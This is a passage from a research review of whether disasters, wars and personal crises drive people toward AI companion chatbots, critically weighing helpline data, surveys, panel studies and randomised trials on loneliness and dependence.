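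The number of pandemic-related blocks fell from 5,292 in 2020 to 1,302 in 2021. This shows that people lost interest in the pandemic as a topic, much as the students who followed the news after September 11 grew weary of it, but not that they used SimSimi less. A lonely man who chatted every night about football would not appear in the data. The researchers also filtered out sexually explicit and abusive messages, which removed 13% of what users wrote and probably some of the angriest and most romantic conversations.

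The study also did not follow individual users. Ten blocks might come from ten people who each mentioned the virus once, or from one person who depended on SimSimi. The researchers suggest that people rely on chatbots for support when they can't get it from others, but the logs don't record who else the users could talk to.

Jiang, Zhang and Pian (2022), in *Chatbot as an emergency exist*, came closer to individual users through interviews and ethnographic research with Chinese women who used Replika during the pandemic. They identified five types of experience:

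- a companion buddy
- a diary that responds
- a program for handling emotions
- an electronic pet
- a tool for venting

The principle of functional similarity suggests that these types affect what a companion replaces. A woman who uses Replika as a diary may write less in her notebook, while one who treats it as a buddy may call a friend less often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these forms of empathy helped the women cope and improved their well-being. But the study relied on the women's own accounts and had no comparison group. The women were also probably unusual, because Replika had no Mandarin version when the pandemic began and they would have needed good enough English to confide in it.

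Neither study can measure dependence, because neither tested what happened when people tried to cut down or lost access. Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, examined the mental health harms from emotional dependence on Replika. They used grounded theory, building their categories from what users described instead of testing a hypothesis. This method can show what dependence is like, but not how common it is or whether lockdown made it more common.

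### Loneliness in Israel after October 7

A war can leave people lonely even when they're surrounded by others. The best evidence with a proper baseline comes from Sahar, an Israeli helpline where people in distress chat by text. Its users were writing to people rather than an AI, but like people who turn to a chatbot for company, they wanted someone to write to at a bad moment.

Grimland, Benatov and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time emotional distress during a national trauma*, compared 6,020 chats from October 7, 2022 to the end of May 2023 with 11,503 chats from the same months a year later, which began with the Hamas attack on Israel and continued into the war that followed. Because the months and service hours were the same, neither seasons nor longer opening times can explain the difference. The researchers report the share of chats about each kind of distress. Multiplying by the number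 of chats gives approximate counts:

| Subject of chat | Share before | Share after | Chats before | Chats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 14.7% | 19.0% | 885 | 2,186 |
| Suicidality | 17.8% | 12.9% | 1,072 | 1,484 |
| Depression | 17.8% | 8.2% | 1,072 | 943 |

The share of chats about suicidality fell, but their number rose by nearly 40% because the helpline was so much busier. Only chats about depression fell in number. Chats about loneliness became about two and a half times as common. They also exceeded a forecast based on the previous year, so an existing trend is unlikely to explain the rise.

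The fall in depression chats may reflect who contacted the helpline more than how depressed Israelis were in general. *War impact on mental health and well-being among Ukrainian and Israeli women* surveyed 1,071 women, the Ukrainians in late 2022 and the Israelis between November 2023 and March 2024. It found more depression among the Israelis and more loneliness among the Ukrainians. People who were depressed before October 7 may have felt their troubles were too small to take up a volunteer's time during a war, or new users with other troubles may have filled the queue.

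Grimland and colleagues also found that the initial spike in help-seeking gave way to gradual adaptation, which fits a temporary surge in demand better than a permanent one. But their analysis compares chats, not people, so it can't distinguish someone whom the war made lonely from someone who had been lonely for years and finally wrote in. If either group had turned to a chatbot instead, its makers would have seen the same rise in traffic.

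### A wartime chatbot in Ukraine

In Ukraine, a psychological first aid chatbot called Friend appeared on Telegram on the second day of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Friend follows a script, in which each answer leads to the next question or piece of advice. Frankova and Sijbrandij (2025) say in *Preventing common mental health problems in war-affected populations* that it takes up to 30 minutes. Friend is not an AI companion in the modern sense, but its use shows who turns to an automated conversation when a war gets worse.

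Lahutina and Frankova (2023), in *Implementation of the digital format of psychological first aid*, report that 99,508 people had used the chatbot Friend by September 2023, and that 33,838 of them, about a third, blocked it after the first use. The researchers think these people wanted something the chatbot didn't offer, though some may have got what they came for. Either way, hardly any of this use was likely to turn into dependence. Of the 30,041 people whose answers the researchers analysed between October 2022 and September 2023, only 9.7% reached the last of Friend's four questions about stress.

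New users arrived in bursts. One burst came on 16 December 2022, when a massive Russian attack disrupted the electricity supply, and others came around New Year, during attacks on Kyiv. Lahutina and Frankova could not connect two further peaks to any event, and suggest that word of the chatbot had spread through some channel. They date another peak to 6 April 2023 and link it to the destruction of the Kakhovka dam, but the dam was destroyed on 6 June. Even with correct dates, matching peaks to events by eye is risky in a war, because something terrible happens most weeks and there is usually an event that could explain any peak.

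The monthly figures reveal something that the researchers do not discuss. Among newcomers who answered the first question about stress, the share with severe stress was lowest in the busiest months. These are the three busiest months and the three quietest, leaving out September 2023, when the study was ending:

| Month | New users who rated their stress | Share with severe stress |
|---|---|---|
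| January 2023 | 5,364 | 17.8% |
| December 2022 | 2,456 | 22.2% |
| April 2023 | 1,703 | 25.7% |
| August 2023 | 489 | 37.0% |
| July 2023 | 471 | 44.8% |
| October 2022 | 453 | 36.2% |

The chatbot seems to have attracted a broader and less stressed group of people when it was popular, as one would expect if publicity or curiosity brought many of them. If the surges had consisted mostly of the people in greatest distress, the share of newcomers who were severely stressed should have risen in busy months, and it did not. The number of severely stressed newcomers still rose, from 211 in July to 956 in January, so a surge can include more people in serious need even when most of the extra users are coping fairly well. Replika's half a million downloads may have come from a similar mixture of people.

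Of the users who reached a question about loneliness, 99.6% said they felt lonely. Lahutina and Frankova suggest that the war isolates people and that chatbots attract people who were already lonely. The figure isn't evidence for one explanation over the other, because there is no baseline from before the invasion. It is also so high that it hardly distinguishes one user from another, and the people who reached the question had already chosen to continue. Most users (94.7%) said they were somewhere safe.

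### Chatbots against therapists

People have more reason to return to a chatbot if it relieves their distress, and researchers have also tested whether one can do so in wartime. In *The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (2025), Spytska randomly assigned 104 women with anxiety disorders in active war zones in Ukraine to eight weeks of either daily use of a chatbot called Friend or hour-long psychotherapy sessions three times a week. Spytska describes this Friend as powered by AI, so it is unclear whether it was the same program as the one on Telegram.

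| Measure of anxiety | Reduction with the chatbot | Reduction with therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale | 30% | 45% |
| Beck Anxiety Inventory | 35% | 50% |

The therapists did better on both measures. The trial had no untreated group, so we can't conclude that the chatbot was about two-thirds as good for a tiny fraction of the cost. People tend to enter a trial when they feel especially bad, and some would have improved anyway. If anxiety on the Hamilton scale would have fallen by 25% without treatment, the chatbot contributed only 5 percentage points and the therapists 20.

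Other trials give reason to suspect something similar. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined eight studies with 1,161 participants and found that AI chatbots reduced depression but reduced anxiety no more than the control conditions did. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* found a small benefit for anxiety, which was slightly larger for rule-based chatbots than for AI-based ones.

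A larger Israeli trial included an untreated group, which the Ukrainian trial lacked. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, assigned 995 distressed university students to 12 weeks with a conversational AI, group therapy or a waiting list. The trial began in April 2025, while Israel was at war in Gaza, but the researchers recruited students for their distress, not their experience of the war. On a 21-point anxiety scale, the AI group improved by 2.17 points more than the therapy group and 2.15 points more than the waiting-list group. Group therapy did no better than waiting, so the AI's advantage over therapy is less impressive than it sounds, but the AI did outperform no treatment. It made no difference to symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

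Students who felt a stronger working bond with the chatbot also tended to use it more and improve more. That is encouraging for treatment, but the same bond could make it harder to stop using the chatbot. Neither trial's main results cover dependence, so they can't show whether participants still needed the chatbot once they felt better.

### When the crisis is personal

Personal crises can also lead people to chatbots. *Beyond humanism* retells the story of Julie, a semi-retired woman in her late 50s from Tennessee, who signed up for Replika after a mental health crisis that followed the end of an abusive relationship. She lived with her teenage children, so she was not isolated in the way someone alone in lockdown was.

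For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues collected 53 written accounts from American adults who had turned to a conversational AI in a mental health crisis. They recruited through the website and newsletter of the charity Mental Health America and asked each person to describe the instance they remembered best. They also interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates.

| What led to the conversation | Share of accounts |
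|---|---|
| A distressing event in a relationship | 40% |
| An existing mental health condition getting worse | 28% |
| Feeling overwhelmed by life | 25% |
| Active suicidal thoughts | 8% |

The first group includes people who turned to AI after a father's death, a partner's infidelity or a family fight. These are disruptions in the sense used here, while the second and third groups describe trouble that had built up gradually. By this rough count, somewhat more than half of the accounts involved no sudden disruption, although the two kinds of trouble can overlap. One respondent had a new quarrel with a boyfriend who was already their only support, and explained, "It was him I was having problems with, so I turned to AI".

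This case also shows how a personal crisis can differ from a shared one. In a lockdown, people can't meet their friends but can still phone them, and they all have the same thing to complain about. After a breakup or a quarrel, someone may lose the person they would normally talk to about it. They then lack alternatives, a condition that media system dependency theory emphasises, when they need them most.

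Yet most respondents did have other people in their lives. Only 7.5% had never turned to friends in a crisis, and 15.1% had never turned to family. About a third said they chose AI because no professional or friend was available at the time. Some of them had a regular therapist, but as one clinician pointed out, crises can happen outside office hours. Another third feared that people would judge them, and others didn't want to be a burden. These people used the chatbot mainly to avoid asking anything of the friends they had.

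Nearly four in five respondents were satisfied with their conversation with the AI, but people who found theirs useless or upsetting may have been less willing to spend 45 minutes writing about it. The survey included only people who had used AI in a crisis, so it can't show how many people in similar trouble called a friend instead. Each person also described only one episode, so the accounts are little help in judging whether a lasting habit followed.

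### Use in a crisis and everyday reliance

In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) asked about both kinds of use. They first analysed 230 Reddit posts to find out how people described turning to AI in distress. They then used the findings to write survey questions for 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year.

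In the survey, 56.9% of participants said they frequently used AI to cope with acute distress as it happened, and 52.0% said they frequently used it as an outlet for ongoing concerns. These shares total more than 100%, so at least 9% of participants must have done both, and the true overlap is probably much larger. People who regularly talk to a chatbot about everyday concerns such as work will probably also turn to it in a crisis such as a breakup.

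The reasons people gave make it unlikely that a shortage of therapists is the main cause. Most participants (71.3%) were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. They could choose several reasons for turning to AI instead of a person:

| Reason | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry someone | 62.4% |
| Worried about judgement or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
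| Had nobody they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional help | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional help soon enough | 29.2% |

More people wanted to avoid being a burden than had no one to trust. If that reluctance is a long-standing trait, a crisis will amplify it, because people have more to confide and, in a shared disaster, their friends are struggling too. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that someone who always takes their troubles to a chatbot may have fewer chances to find out that friends would have been glad to help. That is a plausible way for short-term comfort to become a lasting habit.

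About 22% of participants scored at or above the midpoint of a scale of perceived reliance on AI, and 31% did so on a scale of attachment to a particular chatbot or persona. Participants who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year scored about half a standard deviation higher on reliance, though they reported no more benefit than the others. Younger participants relied on AI more than older ones but did not use it more often, which supports the distinction between dependence and frequent use.

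One participant used AI to organise thoughts before therapy sessions, which seems sensible, but had difficulty stopping and felt distressed about needing it. This comes close to dependence as defined here. If researchers had asked only whether AI was helpful, they would have counted this person as a success.

Participants answered only once, so it is unclear whether distress led people to rely on chatbots, reliance made some of them feel worse, or a third problem, such as a failing marriage, led to both. About one in six participants said AI was their only source of support, and 70% of them had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, compared with about half of the whole sample. Varadarajan and colleagues say they cannot tell whether AI had replaced other support or filled an existing gap.

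The next surge may be harder to detect than the one in April 2020. Francola had to download Replika, so she appeared in a count of new users. Of the people who wrote to Ajmani and colleagues, 68% had turned to ChatGPT, which many people already use for work or homework. When an existing user confides in it for the first time after a disaster, there is no new download, and traffic perhaps rises only slightly.

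A change would show up only in what people talk about. Ajmani and colleagues cite an estimate, published by OpenAI in October 2025, that 0.15% of active ChatGPT users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. A single estimate can't show whether this number rises in a crisis or how quickly it falls afterward. Weekly figures on loneliness and suicidal thoughts in each country could show both, if they began before the crisis.

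## Do people turn to chatbots for company after an upheaval or because they were already lonely?

Libby Francola and the people who wrote to Ajmani and colleagues had all turned to a chatbot at a bad time. Their stories don't include people who went through a breakup or lost a parent and never thought of using one. To find out whether upheavals lead people to chatbots, researchers have to start following a broad group of people before the upheavals happen.

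In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn (2026) report surveying 2,149 adults up to four times over 12 months. Half of the participants lived in the United Kingdom, 28% in the United States, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Their average age was 40.

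At each survey, participants reported how often in the past four months they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as advice on life decisions, regular social conversation or company. This is close to how this report defines companionship use. Participants also rated how emotionally isolated they had felt over the same months, completed a broader measure of social connection, and reported major life events such as moving, breaking up, starting a steady relationship or becoming a parent. In each survey, between 26% and 30% reported some companionship use, and the average frequency did not change significantly over the year.

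### Which change came first?

If lonely people use chatbots more, loneliness may lead to chatting, chatting may lead to loneliness, or both. The same correlation would appear in a single survey in every case. Researchers can check which change tends to come first with a panel study, in which they question the same people repeatedly.

Here are two invented participants who rate their isolation from 1 to 7 and their companionship use from 0 to 6:

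| | Survey 1 | Survey 2 | Survey 3 | Survey 4 | Own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leila's isolation | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Leila's use | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Tom's isolation | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Tom's use | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A single survey would show only that Tom is lonelier than Leila and chats more. Tom's loneliness and chatting don't change during the year, so his answers can't show which came first. Leila's can, because she felt more isolated than usual at the second survey, chatted more than usual by the third, and felt more isolated than usual again by the fourth. One person's changes could be due to chance, so researchers look for the same sequence across hundreds of people.

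In simplified form, a panel model does this with two equations, in which every score is the distance from that person's own average:

use at the next survey = a × use now + b × isolation now + error

isolation at the next survey = c × isolation now + d × use now + error

The terms with a and c allow for habits and moods that carry over from one survey to the next. If b is above zero, people chat more after feeling lonelier than usual, and if d is above zero, they feel lonelier after chatting more than usual. The HomeNet researchers also adjusted for where each person started, but four surveys make it possible to compare people with their own usual level.

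This comparison controls for anything about a person that stays the same all year, such as shyness or an unhappy childhood, but like HomeNet's method, it can't control for things that change. If Leila became depressed, she might start chatting more right away because she couldn't sleep, but withdraw from her friends only months later. Her chatbot use would then rise before her isolation without causing it. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure her depression too, or choose at random who uses a chatbot.

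Some participants also dropped out: of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys and 466 completed three, so about a third completed only one or two. If the people who became loneliest were the most likely to stop answering, the estimates could be too high or too low.

### Loneliness first, and perhaps afterwards too

The two measures of loneliness gave partly different results:

| Finding four months later | Emotional isolation | Social connection |
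|---|---|---|
| People who had felt lonelier used chatbots more for company | Yes | Yes |
| People who had used chatbots more for company felt lonelier | Yes | No |

The finding that loneliness comes before companionship use is better supported, since it held on both measures. It fits amplification, because the need was there before the use increased, but differs from HomeNet, in which lonelier people did not go on to use the internet more.

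The evidence that companionship use makes people lonelier is weaker. It rests on a single question about isolation, and the broader measure did not confirm it. Dunn explains the difference in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* by saying that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so a few months of chatting would hardly shift it. That is reasonable, but when researchers try several combinations of measures and only some give a significant result, that result may also be due to chance. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

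The result doesn't conflict with earlier work in which people felt more connected immediately after a chat, because chatting can comfort someone for an evening and still be unhelpful over four months. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are fine for someone starving with nothing better to eat. On this view, someone shut indoors alone in April 2020 was right to try Replika, and the chats would become a problem if they later replaced better company. Dunn also notes that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people, the group that matters most here.

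If isolation increases chatbot use and chatbot use increases isolation, each could reinforce the other, but the effects need not grow over time. If b and d are both 0.1, a one-point rise in isolation leads to 0.1 points more use four months later, which adds only 0.01 points of isolation four months after that. Average use stayed flat over the year, which also suggests that most participants were not in an escalating cycle, although a few could have been while others lost interest.

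### Upheavals did not predict more use

Participants who had been through a major life event did not go on to use chatbots more for company. Those who had been through a breakup were less socially connected four months later, but they did not use chatbots more for company.

This result is only weak evidence that people turn to chatbots because they were already lonely, and only weak evidence against the prediction from research on habits that personal upheavals should lead to lasting new use. This is partly because few participants are likely to have had any one event. If one in 20 had a breakup during the year, that would be about 49 of the 979 who completed every survey. At the overall rate of use, only about 14 of those 49 would have been using chatbots for company, so an increase would have to be very large to be detected.

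The result is better evidence against lasting adoption than against a short surge, because the analysis looks at whether an upheaval predicts more use at the following survey, months later. Suppose a man's girlfriend leaves him in February and he talks to ChatGPT every night until early April. A survey at the end of April would record both the breakup and the chats, but the analysis would test whether the breakup predicts more use in August, by which time he has stopped. Francola's first day with Replika would be easy to miss in the same way.

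Breakups lowered connection, and people with lower connection later used chatbots more, so breakups should have raised use indirectly. This indirect effect was probably too small and too slow to detect. For example, if a breakup lowers connection by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of lost connection raises use by 0.1 standard deviations, then the breakup raises use by only 0.03 standard deviations, about eight months later. Upheaval and loneliness may therefore be two steps in the same process. A breakup would increase chatbot use mainly in people whom it leaves lonely, and many people have friends who keep them company afterwards.

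Lockdown separated nearly everyone from their friends at the same time. None of the events that Hedrih lists does this. Some of them, such as a new relationship or a baby, may leave people with less time or need for a chatbot, which could cancel out increases after sadder events if researchers count them all together. The study is moderate evidence against a large and lasting rise in companionship use after personal events such as breakups and moves, but it provides almost no evidence about pandemics or wars.

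### Few close friends, but not necessarily single

Folk and Dunn's participants came from the general population, while Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied people who already used an AI companion. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, they surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month, and 237 of them also donated chat histories. Robert Kraut, who led the HomeNet study, is a co-author.

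The share of them who used chatbots for company depends on the measure. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described their favourite chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship. Some of these conversations were role-play, in which a declaration of love may be part of a story.

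The researchers measured each person's close network by asking how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters. People with smaller networks were more likely to name companionship as their main use, which supports the idea of an existing need. But the difference was small, about three percentage points for a network one standard deviation smaller. Network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the variation. The link was weaker and not statistically significant when the researchers used people's descriptions of their chatbots instead, and it disappeared when they used the chat histories.

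Single people were slightly less likely than people in relationships to name companionship. Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *From Chatbots to Confidants*, found a similar pattern among 4,641 people in seven countries. Married people and those with higher socioeconomic status were more open to using AI for emotional support, and single people were less open to it. These findings don't fit the picture of the typical user as a single person with no one to talk to. However, a married person can be lonely, and may have troubles with a spouse that they don't want to share with friends.

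Being alone for an hour may matter as much as being lonely. Researchers for Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* asked people when they turned to chatbots, and the usual answer was "When I'm alone." They meant late at night, after a work meeting or before a date, and some were glad of the break from other people. A habit tied to such moments could grow in lockdown simply because people are alone more often.

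### Lower well-being among people who want company

Character.AI users whose main purpose was companionship had lower well-being than the others. The gap was still there when Zhang and colleagues identified companionship use from people's descriptions or from their chats. Heavier use in general, on the other hand, went with higher well-being in the survey data. In simplified form, their model for people's stated main use was:

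well-being = 0.30 × intensity − 0.40 × companionship − 0.31 × intensity × companionship + other characteristics

Companionship is 1 for people who named it as their main use and 0 for everyone else. Intensity combines time spent, the number of chatbots, and how attached people were to them. For people with another main use, such as entertainment, each extra unit of intensity went with 0.30 more well-being. For people who mainly wanted company, the two intensity terms nearly cancel out (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01), so heavy users were about as well off as light ones.

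Among people who wanted company, well-being was about 0.30 lower for each extra unit of willingness to share personal matters with a chatbot, while among the others it was slightly higher. Of the chats with the most personal disclosures, 60.8% were about emotional distress and 18.0% were about suicidal thoughts. People in distress have more to confide, so the chatbot may not have caused their lower well-being.

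Using chatbots mainly for company did not make up for having few close friends. The gap in well-being between people with small and large networks was about the same whether or not they used chatbots this way, which supports neither the rich-get-richer hypothesis nor social compensation. Each extra unit of intensity of use was associated with 0.36 more well-being in people with small networks (one standard deviation below average) but only 0.14 more in people with large ones. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that heavy use weakens the benefit of having friends, but it could equally mean that people with few friends gain more from heavy use. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) links intense use among people with small networks to poor well-being. People with small networks did have lower well-being overall, but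 the coefficients show that the heavy users among them had higher well-being than the light users.

*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a Japanese study with a similar finding, that the positive link between AI companion use and well-being was strongest among very lonely people.

Participants in the Character.AI study answered only once, so the results can't show whether using a chatbot for company lowers well-being or unhappy people are more likely to seek that company. The well-being score also includes loneliness, social support and belonging, so someone who comes to Character.AI because they have few friends will tend to score low from the first day.

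### Dependent but not lonely

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 people who had used companion chatbots at least weekly for a month or more, mostly in the United States. About 12% said they had started for companionship. Curiosity about the technology (31%) and entertainment (26%) were more common reasons.

People with longer sessions were slightly lonelier, but the correlation was only 0.10, so session length accounted for about 1% of the variation in loneliness. How often people chatted was not significantly related to loneliness. After Liu and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, session length no longer predicted loneliness. Neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel bad), a small social network and problematic use were much better predictors. Problematic use includes losing control over chatting or feeling bad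 without it, and is closer to dependence than time spent is.

The researchers then sorted participants into seven profiles. The scores below are in standard deviations from the average user:

| Profile | Share of users | Loneliness | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23.0% | −0.63 | −0.28 |
| Fulfilled dependent users | 18.3% | −0.24 | 0.75 |
| Lonely light users | 14.6% | 0.60 | 0.00 |
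| Lonely moderate users | 13.6% | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| AI-wary light users | 11.9% | −0.54 | −1.00 |
| Socially challenged frequent users | 10.9% | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Disengaged light users | 7.7% | −0.01 | −0.56 |

The three lonely profiles make up 39% of users. Problematic use is highest in a group that is less lonely than average, has adequate social connections and reports that chatbots have improved its interactions with people. If these users are dependent, existing loneliness does not explain it, and a researcher who looked for dependence only among lonely people would miss them. Alternatively, they may be like keen gamers, who score high on such questionnaires because they are absorbed in something they enjoy.

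The profiles overlap too much to be natural types, though. A standard check of how well the groups separate gave a score of −0.04, where 1 means clearly distinct groups and values around 0 mean overlap. Many participants could as easily have been placed in a neighbouring profile. The survey also can't show whether people move between profiles, for example whether a lonely light user becomes a lonely heavy user after losing a job.

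### How common is it?

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots at all, as Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report. The breakdown in Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows how much companionship use depends on age, and Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) gives the overall figures:

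| Age | Use chatbots for emotional support or advice | Use chatbots for companionship |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 7% |
| 30–49 | 13% | 6% |
| 50–64 | 4% | 2% |
| 65 and over | 2% | 1% |
| All adults | 10% | 4% |

Other surveys give much higher figures. *From Chatbots to Confidants* puts the share who use AI for emotional support at 31.5% in the United States, about three times Pew's figure, and 59% in the United Kingdom. eWEEK's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found that a third of British adults had used AI for emotional support, company or social interaction, nearly 10% weekly and 4% daily. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 and found that 31% of those who used chatbots at least weekly used them for personal and emotional support.

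Barbier and Marchandon (2026) report in *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* that nearly half of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot by early 2026. Most of those surveyed also found it easy to talk to friends (68%) or parents (61%), so many of them probably had someone to confide in.

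Much of the difference between surveys probably comes from the questions they ask. Someone who once asked ChatGPT how to word an apology might count that as emotional support in one survey and not in another. If a researcher used Pew's 10% as the figure before a crisis and 31.5% from a different survey as the figure after it, use would appear to have tripled even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

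In June 2026, 39% of American adults thought that chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, 19% thought they do more to help, and 27% were unsure (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). Most respondents don't use chatbots this way, so these are mainly opinions about other people. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support and also the most likely to think they hurt lonely people (49%). Some of these younger adults may be embarrassed to admit that they confide in a chatbot, so surveys may understate use.

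## Does using an AI companion reduce contact with people?

People who use AI companions decide how much to chat, so even a year-long survey like Folk and Dunn's can't show whether chatting changes their social lives. Experiments can, because researchers decide at random who chats and with what. In the trials so far, people who chatted for a few minutes a day over three or four weeks mostly kept up their contact with others, but studies of people who chose to use a companion are less reassuring.

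### Four weeks of ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team, from MIT and ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, randomly assigned each person one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and one of three kinds of topic. Some participants could discuss anything, while others got a daily prompt that was either personal, such as what they were most grateful for, or impersonal, such as how historical events had shaped technology.

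The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with family and friends, emotional dependence (needing the chatbot and feeling distress without it) and problematic use (compulsive use that does harm). The last two together come close to dependence as defined here. These are the significant differences after four weeks, as regression coefficients:

| Assigned condition | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
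|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics, compared with free choice | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

These differences are all small. The researchers report no significant difference in socialising between the modes or topics at ordinary levels of use. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent.

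The researchers compared people who had chatted for equally long, so the coefficients are not quite the effects of the random assignment. The mode affected how long people chatted, which averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Someone who chatted for six minutes a day was therefore typical of people using the engaging voice but keener than most text users. Comparing the two could make text look worse than it is.

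Across all the conditions, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but socialised slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so either change could be due to the holidays or the time of year.

### The minutes that people chose

More worryingly, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier (0.03), more dependent (0.10) and with more problematic use (0.04), and they socialised less (−0.05). These are correlations rather than experimental effects, because the researchers randomly assigned only the mode and the topic. Participants chose how long to chat beyond the five-minute minimum, and their daily averages ranged from about one minute to 28.

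As in the HomeNet trial, adjusting for how lonely people were at the start can't account for what happens to them during the study. Someone whose flatmate moves out in the second week may chat more to fill the evenings and end the month lonelier, even if ChatGPT didn't cause the loneliness. To measure the effect of the extra minutes, researchers would have to randomly assign people to chat for either five minutes or half an hour a day.

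Fang and colleagues also found that people who had used companion chatbots before the study were more dependent on ChatGPT at the end of it than other participants were. This fits amplification, since they already had the habit, but it is another correlation. Most participants (71.5%) had never used a companion chatbot.

### Replika against word games

A smaller trial did include a group without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof. After 21 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (satisfaction with friendships, family and social life) or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

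This result is good evidence against a large effect on newcomers, but not against a small one. Only 155 people finished, about 78 in each group, and a trial of that size can reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more. The social health questionnaire also mainly measures how people feel about their social lives, so a participant who was happy with their friendships but saw friends an hour less each week might score the same as before.

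The one difference between the groups was that Replika users felt a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to after one week and again after two (about 1.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 for the word-game players). The chats could have encouraged them to seek people out or left them wanting something more. By day 21 the difference was no longer significant.

The average could also hide differences between people. The researchers point to anthropomorphism, the tendency to see the chatbot as human-like. They asked participants whether Replika was conscious and whether it could feel pain or love, plan, or act morally. People who had wanted company more on the first day saw Replika as more human-like (correlation 0.40), and people who saw it as more human-like reported a greater impact on their relationships (0.52). Loneliness on the first day did not predict anthropomorphism,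 so wanting company may matter more than feeling lonely.

The researchers estimated how much of the link between wanting company and social impact runs through anthropomorphism by multiplying the two steps:

0.54 × 0.30 ≈ 0.16

The whole link was 0.29, so anthropomorphism accounts for somewhat more than half of it. But the researchers did not assign anyone to see Replika as human-like, so the steps could have other causes. Participants also mostly welcomed the impact. People who saw Replika as more human-like tended to say it had helped their relationships, but their social health scores did not change more than other people's. They may have given the chatbot credit because they liked it.

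Four weeks after the trial, only 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey (22%) had kept using it at all, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players (62%). Six Replika users were still chatting with it. So when researchers choose the users, few form a lasting habit, and most people who download Replika also seem to stop using it.

### Comfort now, no change later

Other experiments measure how people feel immediately after a chat. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, in single sessions and in a week-long study. It helped more than watching YouTube, journaling or talking to an assistant built for tasks, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. People seemed to benefit because they felt heard.

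As with Folk and Dunn's results, people can feel comforted right after a chat and still show no benefit weeks later. In a study by Li, Folk and colleagues, described in the same article, daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot. But the people in the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a friendlier chatbot does people more good or more harm. They adjusted an AI model's internal workings to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

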